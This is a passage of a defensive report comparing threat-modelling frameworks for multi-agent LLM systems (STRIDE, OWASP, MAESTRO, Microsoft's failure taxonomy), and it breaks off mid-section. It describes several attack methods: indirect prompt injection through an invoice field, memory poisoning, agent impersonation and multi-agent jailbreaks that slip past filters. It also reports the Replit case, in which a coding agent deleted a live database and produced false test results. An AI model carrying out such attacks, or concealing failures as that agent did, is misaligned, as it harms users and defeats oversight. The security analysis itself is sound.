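# Threat modelling for multi-agent LLM systems: the main threat categories and how published guides compare

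## What a threat model is, and what changes when several agents share a task

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents share a task. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step and can act through tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. Typically one agent plans the work, others carry out the parts, and another checks the result. Developers split a task this way to handle more work at once or to combine specialised agents. The split also adds places where a mistake or an attack can enter and spread. Since 2025, security bodies, companies and researchers have published several guides to what can go wrong. The guides adapt threat modelling, which engineers developed for ordinary software.

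### The four questions

The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by a working group of fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system "to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". A threat model is a structured account of a system that answers four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

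In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Shostack (2024) explains the wording of the questions, which took from 2006 to 2014 to settle. The first question calls for a picture of the system, which can be a whiteboard sketch. It uses "working on" rather than "building" so that a team looks at the part it is changing now, while it is still easy to change. The second avoids the word "threat" because people argue over what counts as one, and because an executive should be able to answer it as well as an engineer. The third allows a team to mitigate a risk, eliminate it (by dropping a feature, for instance), accept it or transfer it to someone else. The fourth covers whether the work was effective and efficient. The Manifesto's version reads "a good enough job", which Shostack thinks helps beginners but draws attention away from the long run.

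### STRIDE and the trust boundary

Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 magazine article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, matches each type to the security property that guards against it. Its worked example is a company that collects sales files from its sales staff on a central server.

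- Spoofing is a false claim of identity, which authentication should stop: a fake collection server could gather everything the staff try to submit.
- Tampering is unauthorised change to data, a breach of integrity: someone could add a false entry to the list of sales systems and feed in invented figures.
- Repudiation is taking an action and then denying it: a salesperson could overwrite earlier figures and plausibly claim not to have done so.
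- Information disclosure leaks data to people who should not have it, a breach of confidentiality: a competitor could read the list of salespeople.
- Denial of service crashes or overloads a system so that it is not available: an attacker could block the server on the last day of a quarter.
- Elevation of privilege gives someone rights beyond their authorisation: an attacker who gets the collection process to run his own code can then spoof, tamper or deny service.

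To apply the list, the modeller draws a data-flow diagram showing the processes, the data stores, the flows between them, and the people and services outside the system. A process is open to all six types of threat; a store or a flow is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service; an outside party is open to spoofing and repudiation.

Dotted lines on the diagram mark the trust boundaries, which are points where data or instructions pass between parties that should not trust each other by default. Hernan and colleagues write that "you don't trust what's on the other side". According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a call that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication and authorisation, and designers may have to validate or block the data that crosses with it.

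The 2006 article acknowledges that the method cannot show that components which are each immune to spoofing stay immune once they are joined into a system. According to the article, threats often appear only when systems are joined, because joining two systems tends to break an assumption that one of them relied on. The article is about ordinary software, but a multi-agent system consists largely of such joins.

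### The parts of a multi-agent system

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) names four roles that agent frameworks use without defining them explicitly. A planner breaks a goal into subtasks and often delegates them to other agents, sometimes along with permissions. An executor carries out a subtask, usually through a tool. A verifier judges other agents' output without changing it, while a refiner revises that output. A refiner's changes can introduce new risks. In one of the paper's scenarios, a filter cleans up a database query but loses a detail of its context, so the query returns wrong or sensitive data.

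Agents exchange messages and often read and write the same text, memory or files, which form their shared context. *Agentic AI* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks, distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which persists. Each agent also holds permissions, often through a machine account or an access key rather than a person's login. A human reviewer may approve certain actions. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends marking those approval points on the map of the system and, where several agents cooperate, recording which agents may trust which others, and for what.

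Two open protocols carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. A server offers functions the model can run, documents it can read and ready-made prompts, and a client inside the agent's application connects to the server. MCP's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol specification says implementers should treat a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

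The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes how an agent publishes a card stating what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent then sends it messages, opens a task, follows the task's status and receives the output. The calling agent cannot see the other's tools, memory, model or plan. A threat modeller can therefore only partly answer the first of the four questions when someone else owns the other agent.

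### A running example: four agents that pay invoices

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. The planner takes each new invoice and assigns the work. The first executor, the reader, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from the invoice. The second executor, the payer, prepares the payment and sends it through a bank tool. Only the payer has access to the bank. Before the payment is sent, the verifier compares it with the company's purchase orders. All four agents read and write a shared log, which records what each agent did, and a long-term memory, which holds facts about suppliers such as their usual account. A person approves any payment above $10,000. The agents exchange messages over A2A, and the payer reaches the bank tool over MCP.

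This system has six trust boundaries.

1. Boundary 1 runs between the suppliers and the reader. Outsiders write the invoices, and the reader has to take in whatever text they contain.
2. Boundary 2 runs between each agent and the others. Task assignments, extracted details and verdicts all cross it as messages.
3. Boundary 3 separates the agents from the shared log and the long-term memory. Whatever one agent writes there, the other three may later read.
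4. Boundary 4 lies between the payer and the bank tool. Payment orders go out, and tool descriptions and confirmations come back.
5. Boundary 5 lies between the verifier and the purchase orders, which another department keeps. The verifier's judgement can be no better than these records.
6. Boundary 6 lies between the agents and the person who approves large payments. The approver sees a summary that the agents wrote and returns a yes or a no.

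Boundary 2 is debatable because all four agents belong to the same company. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, divided its system into eight zones and assumed that flows inside a zone were secure. If the invoice system had a single zone around its agents, that rule would remove every message between them from the analysis. Hernan and colleagues faced the same dispute over a flow inside a trusted area, and chose to study the exposed flows most closely without assuming that the inner ones were free of risk. The inner flows in the invoice system deserve closer study than that approach gives them, because a supplier's words can reach the payer through the reader's message.

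The typical attack across boundary 1 is prompt injection, in which the model follows text in an agent's input as an instruction even though it didn't come from an authorised party. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the model will read on a user's behalf. An instruction in an invoice's notes field to record a new bank account would be an indirect injection.

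### Why the older methods fit badly

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), an agent may react differently to the same input depending on the context, its internal state, the sampling settings and the choice of model. If the verifier rejects a false invoice in a test, it may still accept the same one later. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore advises teams to reason about ranges of behaviour, and to rank risks by impact instead of multiplying impact by likelihood. In a product used worldwide, a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day. The post contrasts this approach with traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes that teams can mitigate every risk completely. That is a little unfair, because the 2006 article told readers to repeat the analysis until they were comfortable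 with the threats that remained.

A second difficulty is that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. Conventional payment software can store or print the notes field of an invoice without acting on its contents, but a language model reads the field along with its instructions. OWASP attributes the hijacking of agents' goals to this lack of separation. Checks at boundary 1 still help, since software can confirm that an amount is a number and a date is a date, but they cannot establish that a well-formed sentence will have no effect on the model.

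The control flow, or the order in which steps happen, also takes shape only at run time, because the model picks the next step. A diagram can show that the payer can call the bank tool, but not what will lead up to the call. The security consultancy Bishop Fox raises a related objection in *Taking Maestro in Stride*, which is that STRIDE assigns threats by type of element, while an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. Bishop Fox considers STRIDE enough for an agent that only fetches travel profiles and approved vendors from an internal database and makes no decisions of its own, because an ordinary program in its place would face materially the same threats.

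Memory adds another risk because it can outlast the session that filled it. If the false account number reaches the invoice system's long-term memory, the system may pay the attacker when next month's genuine invoice arrives from the same supplier, even though that month's input contains no hostile text. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) stopped keeping its own sessions in July 2026, but this does not remove the problem, since applications may still carry state from one call to the next. The MCP maintainers suggest that a server issue a reference which the model then passes back as an argument, so that the reference travels through text the model can see.

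These difficulties add up when an attack takes several steps. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines a STRIDE review of a company's AI assistant in which the mail intake, the document search, the planner and the tool connections each pass. He compares this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that an attacker could exploit without any action by the victim, and argues that each step of such an attack works as designed. His review is a reconstruction, not the record of a real one that missed the flaw, but the invoice system illustrates his argument. Suppose the hostile invoice is for $8,000. The reader extracts the new account number accurately, the planner assigns the payment to the correct agent, and the payer uses only the access it has. The verifier finds that the supplier and the amount match a purchase order, which contains no account number, and the sum is too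 small to reach the human approver. The money goes to the wrong account although no login failed and nobody altered a message on its way. Hernan and colleagues had advised readers not to get too caught up in tracing the follow-up consequences of a threat. That advice was sensible for a sales database, but here the loss comes entirely from those consequences.

STRIDE is still useful for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applied it to OpenClaw, a program that runs agents on a user's own machine. Working from three main trust boundaries, the study found that four of the six threat types applied and turned them into specific targets for a code audit. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), which deals with agents that make irreversible transactions, treats checklists such as STRIDE as useful for breadth but inadequate for attacks that steer an agent's decisions. So the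 modeller has to follow paths across the trust boundaries as well as inspect each part.

Shostack warns that as a threat model covers more of a system, people can act on a smaller share of its findings. He prefers each team to model the part it is building, ideally in collaboration with the other teams. That is good advice for most software, but in the invoice system, the team responsible for the payer could examine boundaries 2, 3 and 4 carefully and never learn that the purchase orders behind boundary 5 contain no account numbers.

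## How OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance sort threats

A team looking for threats to the invoice system can start from published guides. OWASP publishes a numbered list of threats, grouped by what an agent can do. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that works on cloud and AI security, publishes MAESTRO, which divides a system into layers and groups threats by the layer where they arise. An OWASP guide from April 2025 combines the two by applying the list layer by layer.

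### OWASP's list of seventeen threats

OWASP first issued *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025, with threats numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16 and T17. The list covers only threats that agents create or change, and OWASP refers readers to its other publications for the rest. Prompt injection has no T-number because it is already the first entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, an older list for software built on language models. In the agentic list, prompt injection is a way for attackers to bring about other threats.

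A reader finds the relevant threats by answering six questions.

1. Does the agent itself determine the steps needed to reach its goals?
2. Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions?
3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations?
4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services?
5. Does it need people to take part in order to reach its goals or work effectively?
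6. Does it rely on several interacting agents?

A yes to any question leads to a group of threats. The last column below gives the question for each one.

| Number | Threat | What happens | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false or hostile data in an agent's memory, and later decisions rely on it. | 2 |
| T2 | Tool misuse | Deceptive input leads an agent to abuse a tool while staying within its permissions. | 3 |
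| T3 | Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions, such as inherited roles, to take unauthorised actions. | 3 |
| T4 | Resource overload | An attacker exhausts the system's computing power, memory or outside services. | 3 |
| T5 | Cascading hallucination attacks | A plausible falsehood spreads through memory, tools or other agents and grows. | 2 |
| T6 | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects an agent's plans or objectives. | 1 |
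| T7 | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | An agent takes harmful or forbidden actions in pursuit of its goal, sometimes with no attacker involved. | 1 |
| T8 | Repudiation and untraceability | Poor logs prevent anyone from tracing or accounting for an agent's actions. | 1 |
| T9 | Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user, or steals an agent's long-lived identity. | 4 |
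| T10 | Overwhelming the human in the loop | Too many or too complex requests wear reviewers down until they approve in haste. | 5 |
| T11 | Unexpected remote code execution and code attacks | An attacker uses an agent's ability to write and run code to run hostile code. | 3 |
| T12 | Agent communication poisoning | An attacker slips false information into the channels between agents. | 6 |
| T13 | Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring. | 6 |
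| T14 | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits delegation and trust between agents to gain privileges or disrupt work. | 6 |
| T15 | Human manipulation | An attacker uses a compromised agent to mislead people who trust it. | 5 |
| T16 | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP or A2A, for instance to bypass consent. | 3 |
| T17 | Supply chain compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or update enters the agent from a supplier. | 3 |

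The questions shorten the list for a simple agent. A team whose agent works alone and keeps no memory can skip T1, T5 and T12 to T14. For the invoice system, the answer to all six questions is yes, so every threat stays on the list, including T11, even though none of the four agents writes code. The questions also place T16, which covers the protocol agents use to exchange messages, under tools, so a team that went straight to the question about several agents would miss it.

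The list sorts threats largely by their effect, so one cause can appear under many numbers. OWASP gives the example of a workplace assistant with access to a user's email, files and calendar. An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory (T1), send private data out in a calendar invitation (T2), replace the user's request for an email summary with another goal (T6), corrupt customer records under the user's identity (T9), or swap a supplier's bank details so that the user pays the wrong account (T15). The hostile invoice in the running example could also count as T1 or T6. T15 would apply only to payments above $10,000, which a person approves.

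OWASP chose not to follow a fixed method because, it says, methods can put off newcomers who are trying to understand emerging threats, and MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine-learning threats, which fall outside the list's scope. Instead, OWASP explains each threat against a reference architecture, a generic diagram of an agent with its model, tools and memory, and leaves each organisation to choose a method that suits it. This makes the list easy to pick up, but the team has to work out how one threat leads to another, which is how the loss in the invoice system happened. OWASP notes that threats to single agents often lay the foundation for system-wide ones, but the six questions don't include a procedure for tracing that path.

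OWASP provides a set of countermeasures for each of the six questions and divides each set into prevention, response and monitoring. The measures for multi-agent systems include authenticating every message, requiring agents to agree before a high-risk operation, and isolating an agent that behaves suspiciously. OWASP acknowledges that no cryptographic mechanism can yet attest that a language model is intact, so its defence against rogue agents (T13) relies on controlled hosting, adversarial testing and monitoring.

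The December revision also left a contradiction in version 1.1. One passage still says supply-chain risk needs no new threat because the LLM list covers it, but the table of threats includes one, T17.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The longer list does not rank its threats. In December 2025, alongside version 1.1, OWASP published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the risks it considers most critical. OWASP (2025) presents it as a starting point that condenses its wider guidance. The entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced both lists. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the group's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, pairs six of the ten entries with a known incident.

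| Entry | What happens | Incident named at launch | Closest threats in the longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions turn an agent to an attacker's purpose. | EchoLeak | T6 |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | An agent puts a legitimate tool to destructive use. | Amazon Q | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent operate far beyond its intended scope. | None | T3, T9 |
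| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Attackers poison components that an agent picks up at run time. | GitHub MCP exploit | T17 |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language becomes a route to running hostile code. | AutoGPT code execution | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted content changes behaviour long after the first interaction. | Gemini memory attack | T1 |
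| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofed messages misdirect whole groups of agents. | None | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | False signals pass through automated pipelines with growing effect. | None | T5 |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Confident explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. | None | T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own direction. | Replit | T7, T13 |

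The last column pairs entries by title and description and is not OWASP's own mapping. By this pairing, the shorter list combines identity and privilege threats into one entry, and poisoned messages and insecure protocols into another. Four threats have no counterpart among the ten titles: resource overload (T4), untraceability (T8), overwhelmed reviewers (T10) and human attacks on delegation between agents (T14). According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a software vendor's glossary page, each ASI entry refers back to the longer list, so these four may reappear inside other entries. A team working only from the titles would not be prompted to look for them.

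The omission of untraceability is odd, because OWASP gives it its own heading in AIVSS, a separate scheme for scoring the severity of weaknesses in AI systems. AIVSS needs one appendix to map its risks to those in the Top 10 and another to relate them to MAESTRO's layers.

OWASP (2025) says it developed the list through more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. The review board that then evaluated the list included members from NIST (the US standards institute), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Several contributors work for companies that sell security for AI agents. OWASP calls the guidance data-driven, but its announcement describes no incident count or scoring formula for choosing the ten threats, so the list is probably best read as the pooled judgement of people in the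 field.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues go further and describe the ten risks as the lived experience of early adopters, but in the launch account they name no incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. ASI07 and ASI08 are the entries most specific to systems in which several agents work together, so a multi-agent team gets the least evidence about the risks most relevant to it. Such incidents may well have happened without being named.

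OWASP's two documents classify some incidents differently. An attacker added a destructive prompt to the code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and Amazon unknowingly shipped the prompt in an update. The Top 10's leaders use the case to illustrate tool misuse, while the longer list uses it to illustrate supply chain compromise. Supply chain compromise fits better, since OWASP reports that the prompt failed to execute as intended. In the Replit case, a coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. This was the Top 10's launch example of a rogue agent, but the longer list places it under supply chain compromise, even though OWASP blames poor separation of test and live systems, tools without isolation, and unchecked prompts. A team that counts incidents by category would get different totals from the two documents.

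### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025) published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) through the Cloud Security Alliance on 6 February 2025, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. He begins with six older methods, including STRIDE, PASTA (which examines a system from the attacker's side in seven stages) and LINDDUN (which deals with privacy). He considers each useful as a starting point or as part of an analysis, but thinks they do not adequately cover the unpredictability of autonomous agents, attacks on machine-learning models, or interactions between agents, such as collusion.

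MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The right-hand column shows how the layers apply to the invoice system.

| Layer | What it contains | Examples of threats | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The core AI model | Hidden triggers in the model; theft of the model | The language model behind each agent |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that retrieve from them | Poisoned, altered or stolen data | The supplier memory and the purchase orders |
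| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | Harmful code in a library; weak input checks | The code that runs the four agents |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Cloud services or the company's own servers | Compromised software packages; hijacked computing power | The servers the agents run on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing, monitoring and the detection of anomalies | False monitoring data; agents that evade detection | The shared log |
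| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | Poisoned or compromised AI security agents | The payer's bank permissions and the $10,000 rule |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications, users and the marketplace where agents meet them | Impersonation; tool misuse; manipulated goals; false listings | The suppliers, the bank and the human approver |

The layers contain fifty threats, thirteen of them in layer 7. Because threats are sorted by where they occur, the same one can appear in several layers. Denial of service, for example, is listed separately in layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. This repetition is useful when different teams run the databases, the servers and the monitoring, since each team gets a list for its own part. The layers also cover places that OWASP's questions do not. OWASP's T8 concerns logs that are too poor to trace an action, whereas Huang's layer 5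 adds attacks on the monitoring tools themselves, including malicious code that hides an attacker's behaviour.

Sorting by place also has weaknesses. None of the seven layers lists prompt injection by name. Huang mentions it only later, as the main threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of input without tight limits. For layer 6, Huang assumes that companies use AI agents as security tools, so the threats listed are mostly attacks on those agents, with little about mistakes in ordinary access rules. Some components also fit more than one layer. The verifier in the invoice system is a program built with an agent framework (layer 3), a check on other agents' output (layer 5) and a payment control (layer 6), so teams that place it differently will go through different lists of threats.

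Huang adds five kinds of threat that span layers: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one part of the system to reach another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment that passes from one agent to the next. In his example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the infrastructure (layer 4) to gain access to a running agent. The attacker then injects malicious data into the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). A review of the model alone would find the corrupted update but not the infrastructure flaw.

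The procedure has six steps. The team breaks the system down into the layers, works through each layer's list of threats, looks for threats that span layers, ranks the results by likelihood and impact, plans countermeasures, and implements and monitors them. Ranking by likelihood conflicts with Microsoft's advice to rank AI risks by impact alone, and Huang does not explain how to estimate the likelihood of a threat to an agent whose behaviour varies from run to run.

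Huang supplements the layers with eight common designs, each with a characteristic threat. For a design in which several agents communicate, he names attacks on the channel between them and on their identities. For a hierarchy, he names the compromise of a higher-level agent that controls the others. In the invoice system that agent is the planner, which OWASP's six questions would not single out.

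MAESTRO and the OWASP lists are not independent. OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE for agents, and Huang contributed to the Top 10. Agreement between them on a threat is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the seven layers to ten and arranges them in three operational domains, to match the organisation's reference architecture for AI agents. Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management now belong to layers that cut across the rest and enforce what the Alliance calls a centralised "Trust Control Plane". In the first version, monitoring was a separate layer, and attacks on agents' identities came under the ecosystem layer. The change suits a system like the invoice example, where all four agents write to the same log and each needs an identity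 that the others can check.

Version 2 was published on 22 June 2026 as a draft for open peer review, so teams that adopt it now should expect changes. Teams with an existing threat model will have to reassign its components because the layer numbers no longer match. The 2025 guide that combines MAESTRO with OWASP's list uses the seven layers.

### The guide that runs the list through the layers

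OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, published on 23 April 2025, applies OWASP's threat list to real-world systems in which several agents coordinate. An online playbook based on the guide sets out a detailed ten-phase procedure and retells the guide's three case studies. The playbook is an openly licensed derivative, not an OWASP publication, so its phases and wording may differ from the guide's. Its *Overview* presents the layers as a complement to the OWASP list and describes the whole exercise as excessive for a single model call with no tools, memory or autonomy.

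According to *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, the first five phases establish what the team is working on. The team:

- records the system's business purpose and the rules that apply to it;
- assigns every component to a layer;
- identifies likely adversaries, among them the system's own agents once an attacker has compromised them;
- checks the controls at each trust boundary;
- follows each valuable asset from its creation to its deletion.

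The fifth phase would probably have helped most with the hostile invoice. An analyst who traced the bank account number from the invoice to the payment would have found that no agent checked it against an independent record.

In Phase 6, the team reviews the threats from T1 to T15 that belong to each layer, and then further threats from an extended catalogue. It considers how agents' variable output, autonomy, handling of identities and communication with each other could make the threats worse. For every threat that applies, it records the attack scenario, the affected components, the severity and the likelihood. After completing all seven layers, the team works through seven patterns that cross them, such as poisoned data that leads to a harmful action and then spreads to other agents.

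The remaining phases deal with countermeasures. In phase 7 the team looks for controls that prevent, detect, correct or deter each threat, and gives every serious threat at least one preventive and one detective control. It ranks the work by a formula:

priority = (severity × likelihood × implementation gap) ÷ cost

The playbook rates severity, likelihood and cost in words such as "low" and "high", so a team has to choose its own numbers before calculating anything, and the ranking will depend partly on that choice. In phase 8 the team checks the source code for the planned controls, which the six steps of the original MAESTRO do not require. In phase 9 the team records the remaining risks and who is responsible for them, and in phase 10 it produces the documentation.

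### Three case studies

*Case Studies*, another part of the playbook, presents its three cases as plausible scenarios drawn from common designs. None describes an actual incident, so they illustrate the method without showing that it finds real flaws.

The first case is an agent that handles employees' expense claims. It looks up the company's policy in a document store, acts through tools and has a human reviewer. The threats include the agent deciding identical claims differently and applying outdated policy text. The agent may also skip its validation step because its workflow allows steps to run out of order. A compromised agent might delete only certain log entries, leaving an audit trail that looks complete.

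The playbook rates one chain across three layers as the most dangerous pattern in this case. Suppose an employee claims for a hotel upgrade that the policy doesn't allow.

1. In layer 1, the model invents a rule that permits upgrades on long trips.
2. In layer 2, the agent searches the policy documents for support. The search returns the text closest in meaning, which might be a passage that permits better seats on long flights. The passage appears to confirm the invented rule.
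3. In layer 3, the agent approves the claim through its payment tool without waiting for a person.

A check of any single layer could miss this. A tester examining the search would find that it returned the closest passage, and one examining the tool would see an agent using a permission it was meant to have. The error is treating a similar passage as proof. *Agentic Risk Factors* adds that a slightly different output from the model leads to a different search result, action and audit trail, so investigators may struggle to reproduce the mistake. The playbook recommends enforcing preventive controls outside the language model. For example, an ordinary program could refuse any hotel claim above a fixed rate, whatever rule the agent cites.

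The second case is ElizaOS, software for autonomous agents that make transactions on blockchains. A malicious plugin could steal the keys to an agent's wallet, and a faulty agent could repeatedly submit the same costly transaction. Several agents reacting independently to market signals could also crash a token's price. The playbook calls this last threat emergent collusion, although the agents in the example do not coordinate. Since nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction, the playbook recommends hard spending limits and automatic cut-offs rather than controls that act afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the invoice system when the bank cannot recall a payment.

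The third case is MCP. An attacker might impersonate a legitimate client, or set up a false server that supplies poisoned data and captures sensitive information. Other threats can arise without an attacker. An agent may run up costs by overusing a tool, a vague description of a tool's inputs may lead the two sides to interpret the same data differently, and clients that share a server may interfere with one another. The playbook advises teams to treat every MCP server as a trust boundary. In the invoice system, this is boundary 4, between the payer and the bank tool.

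The playbook describes only one of its three cases, ElizaOS, as a multi-agent system. The expense case has one agent, and the MCP case concerns clients and servers. Readers therefore get little practice with problems specific to multi-agent systems, such as a planner passing a poisoned task to an executor. In August 2025, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt extended the guide with findings from multi-agent security research, partly to include risks that nobody has yet observed but that could emerge from open-ended interaction.

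### Two meanings for T16 and T17

The case studies use numbers above T15 for threats identified using the layers. The playbook's extended catalogue, which runs from T16 to T47, uses T16 for model inconsistency (different decisions on identical inputs) and T17 for semantic drift (outdated policy text in the document store). Version 1.1 of OWASP's list instead uses T16 for protocol abuse and T17 for supply chain compromise.

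The dates suggest how this happened. When the guide appeared in April 2025, OWASP's list ended at T15, so T16 was the next free number. If the playbook took its numbering from the guide, OWASP reused T16 and T17 in December. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe version 1.1 as a minor update synchronised with the Top 10, and the new threats do match ASI07 and ASI04. They do not mention the guide's numbers.

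The clash can cause mistakes. If the invoice system's records contain an unresolved "T17", one engineer may check a software library for tampering while another re-indexes the policy documents. Only these two numbers conflict at present, but any further additions to OWASP's list would also conflict, starting with T18. From T16 upwards, a team should record each threat's name, source document and version.

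OWASP lists a second version of another document, *Securing Agentic Applications*, for November 2026. The existing version gives technical guidance on designing and deploying agents rather than classifying threats. The listing gives only a title and a date, so it is unclear what will change or whether OWASP will settle the numbering there.

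## Guides that start from failures, attacker techniques or interactions

OWASP's list starts from what an agent can do, and MAESTRO starts from the layer where a threat arises. Other guides start from the ways a system can fail, attackers' methods, or the effects agents have on each other. The starting point limits what a guide can contain. For example, a catalogue of attackers' methods has no entry for a mistake that two non-malicious agents make together.

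### Microsoft's failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. It lists 27 failure modes, which are ways a system can go wrong with or without an attacker. The taxonomy separates security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also distinguishes novel failures, which occur only in agent systems, from existing failures, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more once a model can act on its own.

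The list has ten novel failures (six security, four safety) and 17 existing ones (ten security, seven safety). Bryan and colleagues name the kind of system most at risk from each novel failure. For all six novel security failures, that is a multi-agent system.

| Novel security failure | What happens | Sample scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions or a model under the attacker's control. | The agent refuses every later request. |
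| Agent injection | An attacker adds a hostile agent to the system. | Ten new agents that always vote alike decide every vote. |
| Agent impersonation | A hostile new agent poses as an existing one, and the others accept it. | Work meant for the security agent goes to a second agent with the same name. |
| Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents. | Each new agent carries a hidden instruction that a certain pattern in a request triggers. |
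| Agent flow manipulation | An attacker ends, redirects or reorders the agents' work. | One agent's output contains the framework's stop word, and the work ends early. |
| Multi-agent jailbreak | The agents' own exchanges produce text that defeats the safeguards. | The last agent but one writes out the full text, so a filter at the entrance never sees it. |

One novel safety failure also depends on messages between agents, although it is titled an "intra-agent" issue. An agent may use harmful language in a message to another agent, and a user who reads the messages to understand a decision then sees that language. The other three novel safety failures, such as an agent putting its task before people's safety, can occur with a single agent. None of the 27 titles refers to collusion, or to an error that grows as agents pass it on.

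According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the red team catalogued failures it had found in the company's own agents, refined the list with other Microsoft groups and interviewed outside developers. The team also analysed designs it expected to see in future, so some entries are predictions.

Failures listed as novel aren't necessarily more serious than those listed as existing. Bryan and colleagues call indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agent systems, but list it as existing because it also affects other AI applications. The hostile invoice in the running example combines indirect prompt injection with memory poisoning, which they also list as existing, so a team that read only the novel entries would miss the attack.

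Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the first version was largely forward-looking, whereas the revision draws on twelve months of red-team work against deployed systems. Microsoft also wanted to account for the rapid spread of open-source agent software such as OpenClaw, the 99 vulnerabilities published for MCP-related software in 2025, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The revision adds seven failure modes:

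- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a component from a third party carries hostile instructions in ordinary language.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task change the agent's goal without fully taking over the agent.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge does not check.
- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** something on the screen that looks harmless to a person misdirects the agent.
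- **Session context contamination:** data planted early in a session biases the agent's later steps.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the trust that these protocols assume, for example through a server that overrides the behaviour of other servers.
- **Capability disclosure:** an agent reveals its tools or the rules for asking a person's approval, which helps an attacker plan.

Only inter-agent trust escalation needs more than one agent. In the invoice system, a compromised reader could tell the planner that it had authority to confirm changes to suppliers' bank accounts. The planner would then start a payment based on a permission that nobody had granted.

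The red team exploited ways around human approval more consistently than any other failure, and indirect prompt injection was its most reliable way into the systems. The 2025 version listed both as "existing" failures. Microsoft says the year's work also falsified some of the original predictions, but its announcement does not name them. The announcement describes frequencies in words such as "high" and "very high" without giving counts, and it does not state how many of the systems had several agents. The results therefore support the attention to injection and approval, but they don't establish how often the six novel security failures occur.

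### MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques

In 2020, Microsoft worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and eleven other organisations on a threat matrix for machine learning. That matrix became MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems.

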